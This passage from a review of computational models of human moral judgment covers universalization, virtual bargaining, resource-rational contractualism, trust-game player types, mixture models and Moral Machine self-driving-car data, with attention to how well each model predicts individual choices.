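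In the second experiment, the condemned person would be tortured to death over several days. Students now acted 44% of the time, and the estimated evaluation bias against acting in general fell from 0.46 to 0.16 standard deviations. Cohen and Quinlan conclude that people weigh how bad it would be to wrongly stand by against how bad it would be to wrongly step in, and that this explains shifts between dilemmas without a second process. A defender of the dual-process account could answer that torture also arouses emotion, which in this case favours acting.

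The model accounted for 89%, 83% and 88% of the variation in the three experiments. When the researchers fitted it to two thirds of the data and predicted the rest, the figures were 82%, 74% and 80%. In *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, Cohen, Quinlan and Liu used American students' ratings to predict the choices of students in Britain and China. The fits were 88% and 91% in two British experiments and 93% in the Chinese one. On held-out data, they were 82%, 89% and 88%.

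All of these figures concern averages. The researchers grouped trials by how much the two value distributions overlapped and whether the more valued person was the one about to die, then predicted each group's average choice and response time. According to the cross-cultural study, the theory makes the average response highly predictable but leaves any single response unpredictable.

The model also relies on more than the measured values. In China, it explained only 32% of the variation until the researchers added a start-point bias, which they estimated from the Chinese answers. This bias was 57% of the distance to the "do nothing" boundary, compared with 10% in the first British experiment. The researchers could use the values to predict the answers, but they had to fit the size of the bias to those answers, and each new group or scenario may need a new estimate. The kind of bias is also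 unsettled, since Cohen and Quinlan found that an evaluation bias fitted their American data better than a start-point bias.

The theory assumes that everybody has roughly the same value distributions and that people answer differently mainly because the decision process is noisy. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data count against a strict reading of this for ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. If people differed only by chance, whether someone rated a dilemma higher or lower than other people did one week would not predict whether they did so the next, and the correlation would be near zero. It was between 0.55 and 0.74, so people must differ in something lasting, whether in their values or in their reluctance to act. The obvious remedy is to give each person their own bias and boundaries, and researchers have fitted evidence-accumulation models to individuals' choices between kidney patients.

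### Asking people how they decided

Researchers can find out more directly whether someone relies on rules or on consequences by asking them. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2026) introduces a 12-item questionnaire for people who have just decided a dilemma. It measures how far they relied on rules, cost-benefit reasoning, intuition and deliberation in that decision.

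In one study, 380 participants each decided two realistic dilemmas, such as whether a surgeon should give a donor heart to the next patient on the waiting list or to a younger one with better prospects. Reliance on cost-benefit reasoning strongly predicted choosing the option with better consequences, and reliance on rules even more strongly predicted rejecting it. Once the analysis included both, neither intuition nor deliberation significantly improved the prediction.

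The answers support half of the dual-process account. People who relied more on cost-benefit reasoning also reported more deliberation (a correlation of 0.68). The account also links rule-following to gut reactions, but people who relied more on rules reported less intuition (−0.31). Cheung and colleagues note that Greene's theory can accommodate this, because consciously applying a rule is a form of reasoning.

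The scale is limited as a predictor of individuals' choices because participants filled it in after they had chosen. One item even asks how important it was that the chosen action broke no rules, which comes close to asking what they chose. The study also reports regression coefficients rather than accuracy on held-out answers, so there is no score to compare with a ceiling.

A forecaster could more easily use two older questionnaires from the same study, because they ask about general moral attitudes and people could complete them before seeing any dilemma. One measures willingness to harm some people for the greater good, and the other measures belief in absolute moral rules. Each predicted choices when used alone, but the coefficients were 0.42 to 0.60 in size, compared with 1.52 to 2.24 for the reports of relying on rules or cost-benefit reasoning. When the analysis included those reports,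 the general attitudes had no significant effect.

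## Rule-breaking and fairness: universalization and bargaining models

Contractualist models are meant to explain everyday moral judgments that rules and consequences alone seem to predict incorrectly. Skipping a queue or handing in a report late, for example, may break a rule without hurting anyone, or may seem wrong even though it breaks no rule and does no harm.

### The fishing hook

In 2020 Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed, in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, that people sometimes judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. They call this universalization. The words "felt free to" matter because society would collapse if everyone actually became a dentist, but nothing bad happens when everyone feels free to become one, since few people do.

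In the main example, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more fish. The hook does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use it and knows that none of the others will. In one version, the others are happy with the fish they have. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided against it because they worry about the fish.

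The model needs two inputs: the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, nᵢ, and a function U(n) that gives the group's welfare when n people do it. It compares a world in which nobody acts with one in which everyone who is interested does:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\tau\,(U(0)-U(n_i))+\beta}}$$

The parameter τ sets how much the imagined harm matters, and β sets how often people approve when there is no harm. Let U be 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they die out. With τ = 1.39 and β = −1.15, the model predicts that 76% of people will approve when nobody else is interested and 44% when everybody is. These are the rates observed among 608 participants. As with process dissociation, matching two rates with two parameters proves little, so the evidence has to come from cases where rival models make different predictions.

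An outcome-based model compares what will actually happen with and without John's hook. One hook harms nobody, so the model predicts equal approval in both versions. A rule-based model also predicts no difference, because the vacationers have no rule against the hook. A more pessimistic outcome-based model assumes that everyone who is interested will go ahead. It predicts disapproval only if John's hook could determine whether the fish survive, and with 19 other users they would be lost anyway.

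A fourth possible explanation for the drop from 76% to 44% is that participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a social norm and condemned John for breaking it. To test this, the researchers ran a version in which all the vacationers were interested in using the hook but stuck to traditional fishing on principle. They varied only whether heavy use of the hook would kill the fish. Approval was 93% when it would not and 51% when it would, although the norm was equally strong in both cases.

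They also tested whether participants were thinking only of John's own interests, using a version in which he ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish disappeared. Approval still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen were interested too.

These effects on averages are large, but they improve predictions about individuals only modestly. In the first experiment, guessing "acceptable" for every participant would be right about 60% of the time. Switching to "unacceptable" when the others are interested raises this to 66%, the population ceiling for those two questions.

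### Who changes their answer

In the fourth study, each of 350 participants judged John's use of the hook six times, with between 0 and 19 other people interested in using it. Some participants read that the fish would die out with seven users, and others that this would happen with 13. Of all participants, 55% always approved and 18% never did. Among the other 27%, approval fell mainly at the point where harm would begin, in both versions.

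More than half of the participants always approved, so "acceptable" was the majority answer however many people were interested, at least when both versions are combined. Someone who knew nothing about a participant therefore could not have guessed that participant's answers any better by using the universalization model.

The researchers fitted τ and β only to the 27% whose answers varied. They compared two versions of U: the idealized step from no harm to collapse, and one based on a separate group's ratings of how well things would go with different numbers of users. The second fitted better, with an Akaike information criterion (AIC) of 609 against 621. AIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better. If these totals cover all of the roughly 570 answers from this group, the better version assigned a typical probability of about 59% to the answers people chose,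 compared with 58% for the other version and 50% for a coin flip. A clear improvement in AIC can therefore make very little difference to predicting a single answer.

More than 27% of people may universalize, because a constant answer doesn't reveal the principle behind it. Those who always approved may have reasoned that one hook does no harm. Some who always disapproved may have thought that even one hook would do harm, as did about 15% of the people who rated the outcomes. But a person with τ = 2 and β = −5 also universalizes, and would approve 99% of the time below the threshold and 95% above it. In the version where the fish die out at seven users, this person has an 81% chance of approving all six times and being counted among those who never change their answer.

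The repeated questions may also have encouraged participants to be consistent, since only one number changed each time. But some of the 27% probably changed their answers by chance. Chance would not make the changes cluster where harm begins, so at least some of this group must have been doing something like universalizing.

In an experiment, 180 children aged 4 to 11 judged two stories, and 79% gave the same answer to both. 14% changed their answer in the direction that universalization predicts, and 6% changed in the opposite direction. If random changes are equally likely in either direction, they account for about 6 of the 14 percentage points, so universalization explains the change in only about 8% of the children.

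### Virtual bargaining

Universalization is a shortcut for cases that involve many people. When only two people are involved, someone can imagine the negotiation. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, call this virtual bargaining. They propose that people think it is acceptable to break a rule when those affected would agree to the violation if they could discuss it.

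Participants read about a rich stranger who offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbor's property, such as painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. The offer ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in another condition the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son. Each of 360 participants judged ten kinds of damage at a single offer. Another 100 people said how much money it would take for Hank to let the stranger do the same things to Hank's own property.

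Approval rose with the offer and fell with the compensation that people would demand for the damage. A strict ban on touching other people's property predicts neither effect, and a more lenient rule allows only the second. Both effects are expected if participants imagine a deal, but they would also appear if participants were simply adding up gains and losses, or if they assumed that Hank cares somewhat about his neighbor.

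To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked how much of the money Hank should give the neighbor. Many participants chose an even split, while others chose roughly the cost of the damage. Both are natural outcomes of a negotiation, but each of the other two theories predicts only one.

A second study tested whether a combination of the two could explain the results. Hank can now earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve, and he has read about Carol, whose house someone else painted by mistake. Carol has as good a claim to a share as Steve if Hank should share the money out of concern for people whose houses have been repainted, but only Steve has a claim if the reason is that Hank needs his agreement. Of 163 participants, 42% said that Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and none said that he should pay only Carol. Only 2% chose giving the money to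 charity, which would probably do the most good.

This is strong evidence against the rival explanations, but another 42% said that Hank should refuse the offer, so even the best single guess about a participant's answer was wrong more than half the time.

The first study has a similar split. Nearly 60% of participants rejected every request they saw, and the researchers describe them as fitting the strict rule. This may overstate how many people follow such a rule, because each participant saw only one offer. Someone offered $100 might have refused every request because $100 would not satisfy the neighbor, but might have accepted $1 million. Seeing only one offer also means that no individual's answers can show sensitivity to both the damage and the money. The researchers fitted their regression to the average answer for each combination of offer and damage, so it does not measure how well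 the model predicts each person's answers.

People who refuse may also be imagining a negotiation with a difficult neighbor. Participants were more likely to favor taking the money and sharing it when told the neighbor was reasonable than when told he was unreasonable. Across 727 participants, this description accounted for about 9% of the variation in whether they chose to share. To distinguish the two kinds of refusal, Levine and colleagues suggest telling participants that the neighbor would be happy with the deal but is out of town. People who follow a strict rule should still refuse, but people who had imagined an angry neighbor should change their minds.

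### Cutting in line

Awad and colleagues asked 301 people whether each of 25 reasons for skipping a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security was acceptable. Participants also rated how cutting in would affect the person doing it and various people in the line, and how it would affect everyone if all people in that situation did the same. This last rating, which measures universalization, was most closely related to their verdicts. The benefit to the person cutting in had no clear influence.

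Approval varied gradually from one scenario to the next, which Awad and colleagues take as a sign that people aren't using a simple rule. But a mixture of people with different simple rules would produce the same pattern. Suppose a third of people never allow cutting in line, a third allow it only in emergencies, and a third allow it unless the person wants what the line is for. Approval would be zero, one third or two thirds, depending on the scenario, even though each person follows an all-or-nothing rule.

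Awad and colleagues used correlations and significance tests to identify which features of a scenario influence which ratings, and which ratings influence the verdict. This analysis does not measure how accurately a person's ratings predict their own verdicts, though the same data could be used to measure it, since each person gave both.

White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, built a model that does return a probability. In their scenarios, children wait in line for a snack and one child wants to go to the front. The model assumes that the others would agree if letting urgent cases through benefits everyone in the long run, because each of them will sometimes be the urgent case. The strength of that agreement is

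$$E = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} - \frac{c_L}{c_H-c_L}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

where δ is how much people care about future occasions, c_H and c_L are the costs of waiting for the child who wants to cut and for the others, and α is how common such urgent cases are. With δ = 0.9 and c_L = 1, a pressing need (c_H = 5) that arises half the time gives E = 9 − 1 = 8, so the others should agree. A mild need (c_H = 2) that arises 5% of the time gives about 9 − 21 = −12, so they should refuse.

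The model then combines E with whether the child would get a snack without having waited for it, and turns the total into a probability of approval. Its predictions correlated above 0.9 with the average judgments in both of White and colleagues' studies, but these were the averages they used to fit the model, not held-out data. White and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats all differences between people as random, which they say is unlikely to be right because their participants showed clearly different patterns.

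A perfect score can hide disagreement between people if models are scored only on predicting the majority view. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tests language models this way, using the queue and property scenarios and new ones about a summer camp that bans "cannonball" jumps into its pool. In one case, 88% of people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the line. In another, 70% would let a child jump into the pool to escape a bee. A model that answers "yes" to both gets full marks, but it is wrong about 12% of people in the first case and 30% in the second.

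### When to follow a rule and when to imagine a bargain

If people sometimes follow rules and sometimes imagine agreements, a model has to predict which they will do. Levine and colleagues proposed resource-rational contractualism as a general theory of moral judgment. It holds that people use whichever method approximates a fair agreement well enough for the effort it takes. Following a rule takes little effort and usually works, so imagining a bargain is worthwhile mainly in unusual or important cases.

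Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, give a formula for this choice. They wrote it for AI systems, but it also makes the theory of human judgment more precise. An agent should choose the method m that maximizes

$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Here x_m is the arrangement the method recommends, Δuᵢ is person i's gain from it compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favors arrangements that benefit everyone, because the product is zero if anyone gains nothing.

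Suppose that following a rule gives two people gains of 2 and 3, with a penalty of 0.5, while imagining a bargain gives them gains of 2 and 4, with a penalty of 3. Each method's score is the product of the two gains minus the penalty, so the rule scores higher, 5.5 to 5. If all the gains double and the penalties stay the same, bargaining scores higher, 29 to 23.5. The theory therefore predicts that the same person will follow the rule when the gains are small and imagine a bargain when they are larger.

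Predicting Anna's answer with this theory would require knowing how much effort each method takes her and how well she can guess what others want. Without separate measures of these, the theory can explain any answer after the fact. If she follows the rule, bargaining must have been too much effort, and if she makes an exception, it must have been worth the effort. It is also unclear how anyone could save effort this way, since checking whether a rule gives the wrong answer seems to require working out the right one.

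The queue study offers a rough test of whether people normally rely on a rule to save effort. Half of the participants rated the consequences of cutting in, including what would happen if everyone did it, before giving any verdicts. If people normally rely on a rule, this should have changed some of their verdicts, but it made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues suspect that people consider the consequences anyway. However, with only about 50 people per location in each question order, the study could have missed moderate effects.

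Recent work has developed the theory more than it has tested its predictions about individuals. The experiment by Levine, Franklin and colleagues used language models, so it provides little evidence about how people choose between methods. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works towards a probabilistic model of the process. Le Pargneux's 2025 review, *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, concludes that virtual bargaining and universalization can both contribute to moral judgments in a variety of settings, which leaves open how often they do and in which people.

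*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) criticizes the theory's account of how people choose a method, arguing that computational capacity alone does not determine the choice. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd objects that the theory struggles with judgments about animals and future generations, and that rule-based and outcome-based theories can explain more than supporters of resource-rational contractualism admit. Levine, Chater and colleagues revise parts of the theory in their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*.

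People with the same values could also disagree because they put limited effort into a judgment. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue in *Bounded Morality* that one person may consider more of those affected, while another considers fewer people but traces the consequences for them further ahead.

### A separate model for each player

van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, started from the assumption that people differ. Their 57 participants played a trust game in a brain scanner. In each round, an investor with ten tokens sends some of them to the participant, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the participant decides how many to return. The investor believes that the multiplier is always four. Only the participant knows that it is sometimes two or six.

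This secret separates motives that usually lead to the same choice. Someone who wants an even split will return half of what they actually have. Someone who feels guilty about disappointing the investor will return half of what the investor thinks they have. A third kind of player, whom van Baar and colleagues call a moral opportunist, follows whichever of these principles is cheaper at the time. If the investor sends all ten tokens, the ideal versions of each type return these amounts:

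| Type of player | Multiplier 2 (player has 20) | Multiplier 4 (player has 40) | Multiplier 6 (player has 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants an even split | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Avoids guilt | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moral opportunist | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model describes each player with two parameters:

$$U = \Theta\,\pi - (1-\Theta)\,\min(\text{guilt}+\Phi,\ \text{inequity}-\Phi)$$

Here π is the share of the multiplied tokens the player keeps. Guilt grows with the gap between the repayment and what the investor expects, and inequity grows with the distance from an even split. Θ measures greed. When Φ is zero, the player counts only the smaller of the two penalties, as an opportunist would. The player focuses on guilt when Φ is negative and on inequity when it is positive.

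van Baar and colleagues fitted Θ and Φ to each participant and tested the model on rounds that they had held out. On average, the squared correlation between a participant's predicted and actual repayments was 0.86. The mean squared error was 5.37, so a typical prediction was off by about 2.3 tokens. By their parameters, 24 participants were closest to wanting an even split, 21 to opportunism, 7 to greed and 5 to avoiding guilt.

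Unlike the correlations with average queue judgments, this score measures how well the model predicts individuals on held-out data. But a model could achieve part of it just by predicting that people return more when they receive more, as most do. A model in which players care only about inequity came within 11 AIC points of the full model, compared with 82 for guilt alone and 229 for greed alone. The held-out rounds also came from the same game and session as the rounds used for fitting, so the score doesn't show how well the parameters would predict someone's behavior in another game or session.

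A single model for everyone would do much worse when the types disagree. Suppose all 57 participants fit their type perfectly and each received 60 tokens. Then 24 would return 30 tokens, 26 would return 20, and 7 would return nothing, for an average of about 22. Predicting that average for everyone would be off by about 7 tokens per person.

### Mixtures of types

Fitting a separate model to each person requires many answers from that person, as in studies of kidney allocation. A mixture model needs fewer. It assumes that there are a few types of people, starts from how common each type is, and updates the probability that a person belongs to each type as they answer. Its prediction is

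$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_k P(\text{type } k \mid \text{earlier answers})\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{type } k)$$

The fishing study shows why this can work better than any single theory. Suppose that 55% of people always approve, 18% never do, and 27% are perfect universalizers who approve only when the number of interested people is below the harm threshold. If half of the questions are below the threshold and half above it, the predictors would score as follows:

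| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assume that everyone universalizes | 64% |
| Always guess "acceptable" | 69% |
| Repeat the person's one earlier answer | 87% |
| Mixture, after one earlier answer | 89% |
| Mixture, after one earlier answer on each side of the threshold | 100% |

Universalization does worst when applied to everybody, even though it is the only theory here that explains why the average changes. It becomes useful once we know whom to apply it to. Someone who approves below the threshold could be a universalizer or could always approve, and we can distinguish the two by their answer to a second question above the threshold. A method that just repeats each person's usual answer can't use that information.

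Real people would be harder to predict, because universalizers sometimes give unexpected answers and the types are not so distinct. The players in the trust game were spread across the whole range of Θ and Φ, including the areas between types. Van Baar and colleagues drew the boundaries by grouping simulated players that behaved alike, so the four types are a convenient summary and don't show that people fall into four separate kinds.

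A mixture model also assumes that a person's type carries over from one question to the next. It can accommodate some switching if the switches follow a pattern, as the opportunists' do. But if people choose a principle according to the stakes and the effort involved, as in resource-rational contractualism, someone who universalizes about fishing hooks may follow a strict rule about a neighbor's house. Testing this would require asking the same people about both cases.

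## Self-driving car dilemmas: the Moral Machine data

Visitors to the Moral Machine website decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The site has collected so many answers that researchers can measure how well a model predicts a person's choices from other people's answers alone, and how much adding a few of that person's own answers improves the predictions.

### Thirteen dilemmas per session

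In each dilemma, the car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that includes a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. The characters may be passengers or pedestrians, and pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal.

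In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The Moral Machine website presents dilemmas in sessions of 13. One is completely random, and the other 12 are two each about gender, age, fitness, social status, number of characters, and humans against pets.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In the age dilemmas, visitors spared the younger group 49 percentage points more often than the older group, so they chose the younger group about three quarters of the time. This estimate is very precise, with a standard error of only 0.08 points, but predicting that every visitor will spare the young would still be wrong about a quarter of the time. The preference for staying on course was only 6 points, so predicting that nobody will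 swerve would be right about 53% of the time.

Knowing a visitor's background does little to help predict their choices. The site also asked visitors about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 answered. None of these had a sizable effect on any of the preferences, and none divided people into groups with opposite preferences. Both men and women, for example, preferred to spare female characters. If the majority answer is the same in both groups, learning which group a visitor belongs to doesn't change the best guess. Differences between countries were larger. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a cluster consisting largely of Latin American ones.

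The visitors chose to take part, many after the site went viral, and Awad and colleagues warn that they may not represent their countries. They probably resemble internet users interested in driverless cars.

### Adding up the pedestrians

The standard way to predict these choices is with a larger version of the feature-weight model that described choices between money and electric shocks. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, give each side of the road a value:

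$$V = \sum_i a_i\, c_i + \sum_m b_m\, d_m$$

Here cᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side, and aᵢ is the weight of one such character. Each dₘ is 1 if a moral principle applies to that side and 0 if it doesn't, and bₘ is the strength of the principle. The difference between the two values then determines the probability of saving the left side:

$$P(\text{save left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_{\text{left}}-V_{\text{right}})}}$$

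Suppose a girl has a weight of 1.3 and an old woman 0.4, and a side loses 0.3 if the car must swerve to save it. If the car is heading for the girl, her side has a value of 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0, and the model predicts that 65% of people will save her. If she is also crossing illegally, and this subtracts another 1.0 from her side, the prediction falls to 40%.

Agrawal and colleagues compared several models on 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. The duty-based model has only two principles: it penalizes a side if the car must swerve to save it, and it penalizes a side for crossing illegally. The utilitarian model has only the weights of the characters. The hybrid has both, for a total of 22 weights. The researchers also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters, which could combine a dilemma's features in any way that helped predict the answers.

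They fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. The models therefore had to predict answers to dilemmas they had not seen, but they had no information about who was answering. Completeness, the share of the possible improvement over a baseline, is calculated here with chance as the baseline and 80.4% as the ceiling:

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness over chance |
|---|---|---|
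| Duty-based | 63.0% | 43% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 72% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 84% |
| Hybrid with six added principles | 76.0% | 86% |
| Final interpretable model | 76.8% | 88% |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 88% |
| Looking up the group's answers | 80.4% | 100% |

An earlier conference paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), got similar results with about 12.5 million decisions. The utilitarian model predicted 73.2% of decisions correctly, and the network predicted 77.4%. A model that counted every character equally, including the animals, predicted only 57.1%.

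The simpler models predicted better than the network when the data set was the size of a large laboratory experiment. In the conference paper, the network's accuracy kept rising until the data set exceeded about 100,000 decisions.

### Using the network to find missing principles

The hybrid model's errors could show which principles it lacked, but many of the largest apparent errors came from unreliable data. In the dilemma with the largest apparent error, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The model predicted that about 12% of people would let the humans die, but according to the data, more than 99% of 649 respondents did.

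Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, in which only 11% to 26% of people chose to kill the humans. With 649 independent answers, chance would typically move the share by only one or two percentage points. A recording error or repeated answers from a single source therefore seem more likely than a real preference for the pets.

Let y be the observed answer, f the true tendency behind it, g the model's prediction and σ² the variance of the noise. The expected squared difference between the answers and the model is then

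$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

Only the first term on the right shows what the model is missing. With millions of different dilemmas, a list of the largest differences will mostly be cases where the noise happened to be large.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the model with the neural network's predictions instead of the raw answers. The network learns from many similar dilemmas at once, so a few strange results influence it less. For the four humans and the pets, it predicted that 17% of people would kill the humans, close to the model's figure. This method works once the network's errors are smaller than the noise in the data. The researchers call it scientific regret minimization because it focuses on errors that a better model could have avoided.

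The choice model's predictions differed most from the network's when a human was crossing illegally and an animal was crossing legally. In an example from the conference paper, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. The choice model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, and the network predicted 80%. In the data, 78% did. The choice model had added the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and together they outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. People seem instead to apply the principle that humans come before animals, so the researchers added that principle to the model.

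A second group of errors concerned age. When the car was heading for a girl crossing illegally, and an old woman was crossing legally, the choice model predicted that 36% of people would save the girl, but 66% did. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle favouring the young. Both principles matched types of dilemma that the site's designers had deliberately created, so the researchers added a principle for each of the six types.

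The six principles raised accuracy by only 0.4 points because the very large errors they corrected were rare among the millions of answers. For the pregnant woman and the cat, for example, reversing the prediction raises accuracy from 22% to 78%. In later rounds, the researchers added principles about doctors and pregnant women, and combinations of principles with swerving and crossing signals. The final model has roughly 200 weights and predicts as accurately as the network.

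A purely statistical search was less successful. Agrawal and colleagues started with all two-way and three-way combinations of the original features and removed those with no clear effect, but the result never got above 75.9%. Such a search can't find the six types of dilemma because they depend on too many characters at once.

The final model is interpretable in the sense that anyone can inspect its weights, but the weights are easy to misread. A dog has a higher weight (0.33) than an old man (0.27), but this doesn't mean people value dogs more, because a separate principle favouring humans adds 1.03 to the human side. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) aims to automate the search for what an interpretable model misses.

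### The same pattern in a different sample

The model's errors also suggested that people don't fully extend the principle of putting humans first to criminals. Agrawal and colleagues tested this and two other findings in new experiments with about 2,000 paid online participants. The experiments confirmed this pattern from the Moral Machine data. Participants saved criminals from the car 9 to 24 percentage points less often than they saved other humans in the same position.

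The percentages were quite different, however. When the car was heading for a criminal crossing illegally and could avoid the criminal only by killing a dog, 37% of Moral Machine visitors saved the criminal, compared with 63% of the new participants. Someone who predicted the visitors' majority answer would have been wrong about nearly two thirds of the new participants.

The visitors must have differed from the paid participants in some way besides clicking at random, or the setting must have changed how people answered. Many visitors may have treated the site as a game, and Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, asks whether they took it seriously and what they did when they got bored. But random clicking can only pull a percentage towards 50%, so it could not turn 63% into 37%.

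### What the 80.4% limit means

Agrawal and colleagues got the 80.4% figure by predicting the majority answer to each dilemma. They tested these predictions on the same answers they had used to make them, and they note that this is the only score in the comparison that doesn't come from held-out data. This method usually overestimates the population ceiling, because the prediction is always correct for a dilemma with only one recorded answer.

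Many dilemmas probably received only one answer because of how the site generates them. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, there are 461 possible combinations of characters for the age dilemmas but 1,168,629 for dilemmas about the number of characters. Varying the car's course, the crossing signals and who is in the car multiplies both figures by 18. If each type received two thirteenths of the 39.61 million decisions, each possible age dilemma received about 730 answers on average, but there was fewer than one answer for every three possible dilemmas about the number of characters. The completely random dilemmas can take more than 14 billion forms, so hardly any would come up twice.

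Suppose that a tenth of the answers came from dilemmas that only one person saw, and the true ceiling for these was 77%. Scoring them at 100% would raise the estimated overall ceiling by 2.3 points, most of the 3.6-point gap between the network and that ceiling.

The network's score is a lower bound on the population ceiling, since the best possible predictor must do at least as well on new dilemmas. The ceiling is therefore probably between 76.8% and 80.4%, and the final model's completeness between 88% and 100%. If the ceiling were 78%, for example, the model would be 96% complete, and additional principles about doctors or crossing signals could hardly improve it.

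The limit applies only to predictors that don't use information about who is answering. If 75% of people spare the young in some dilemma, each person might have a 75% chance of doing so, or three quarters of people might always do so and the rest never.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking people the same question twice, but Moral Machine visitors almost never see a dilemma again, because there are about 26 million possible ones, excluding those that are fully random. The data therefore provide no direct measure of how consistent each person is, or of the limit this sets on how accurately a model could predict their answers. The two age dilemmas in each session could give a rough indication. If everyone had a 75% chance of sparing the younger group in each dilemma, a visitor's two answers would favour the same age group about 62% of the time. A higher rate would suggest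 lasting differences between people, though some of the extra agreement could also arise because certain pairs of dilemmas are easier than others.

### Borrowing from the group

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tested whether a visitor's own answers improve predictions. They reduced the characters and circumstances to 18 features. A female doctor, for example, counts as human, female and a doctor, so a choice about her also gives information about how the visitor values other women and other doctors. The model adds up the weighted features of each outcome, then uses the same kind of choice equation as before to turn the difference between the totals into the probability of each choice.

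Each visitor has their own weights, which the model treats as a draw from a distribution for the group:

$$w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

The vector wᵍ contains the group's average weights. The matrix Σᵍ describes how much each feature's weight varies from person to person and which weights tend to go together. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because it estimates the individual and group weights at the same time.

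The group is useful because Kim and colleagues used only eight answers from each visitor, too few to determine 18 weights. If the dilemmas come in random order, about one visitor in eight will see neither of their two age dilemmas in the first eight. For these visitors, the model starts from the group's average preference for the young and can also use related preferences. If people who give a high weight to pregnant women usually give one to infants too, a visitor's choice to save a pregnant woman raises the model's estimate of the weight they give to infants.

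When a visitor's answers do provide some information about a weight, the model combines it with the group average. For a single weight, the result is approximately

$$\hat w = \frac{w^g/\tau^2 + w_{\text{own}}/s^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2}$$

where τ is the spread of the weight across people, w_own is the estimate from the person's own answers, and s is the standard error of that estimate. Suppose that the group's average weight for youth is 1.0, with a spread of 0.5. Anna once spared an old man instead of a boy, so her own answers suggest a weight of −0.5, but with a standard error of 1.0. The combined estimate is 0.7. The model still expects Anna to favour the young, but less strongly than most people do.

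Her estimate would fall to about −0.07 if there were ten times as much evidence pointing the same way, or to −0.2 if people in the group differed greatly, with a spread of 2.0. The model therefore gives more weight to a person's answers when there are many of them and when the group is a poor guide to its members.

Kim and colleagues selected 10,000 visitors and used the first 13 decisions from each. They fitted the model to the first eight decisions and tested it on the other five, using groups of 4 to 128 people. They also tested three simpler models. The first gave everyone the same weights for the characters, and the second gave everyone the same weights for the features. The third gave each person their own feature weights, estimated only from that person's answers.

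The hierarchical model was more accurate than the other three, and its accuracy rose as the group grew. The two models with shared weights also improved with more people, but the one that treated each person separately did not, because other people's answers could not affect it. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and discuss only the trends, so the gains are hard to state precisely.

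The advantage over shared feature weights is evidence that visitors differ in ways that last at least through a session, because a person's first eight answers helped to predict the last five. But the comparison doesn't show how much a few personal answers would add to a model trained on millions of decisions. The scores are also not directly comparable with those of Agrawal and colleagues, because the dilemmas included passengers as well as pedestrians. Kim and colleagues left open how to combine the individual models into one decision for a car, which other researchers have done by voting.

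Kim and colleagues also analyzed how long 1,727 American visitors took to make 22,451 decisions. People took longer when the model gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities, as evidence-accumulation models of the trolley-type choices also predict. The slower decisions suggest that the model's probabilities were close to equal partly because the visitors themselves were unsure.

### Simulated visitors and real drivers

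Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, questioned the assumption that people's weights follow a normal distribution. They compared the hierarchical model with a neural network, using only simulated participants. For each participant, they drew a set of weights and generated 13 answers with Kim and colleagues' choice equation. The weights were normally distributed in some simulated populations and skewed in others.

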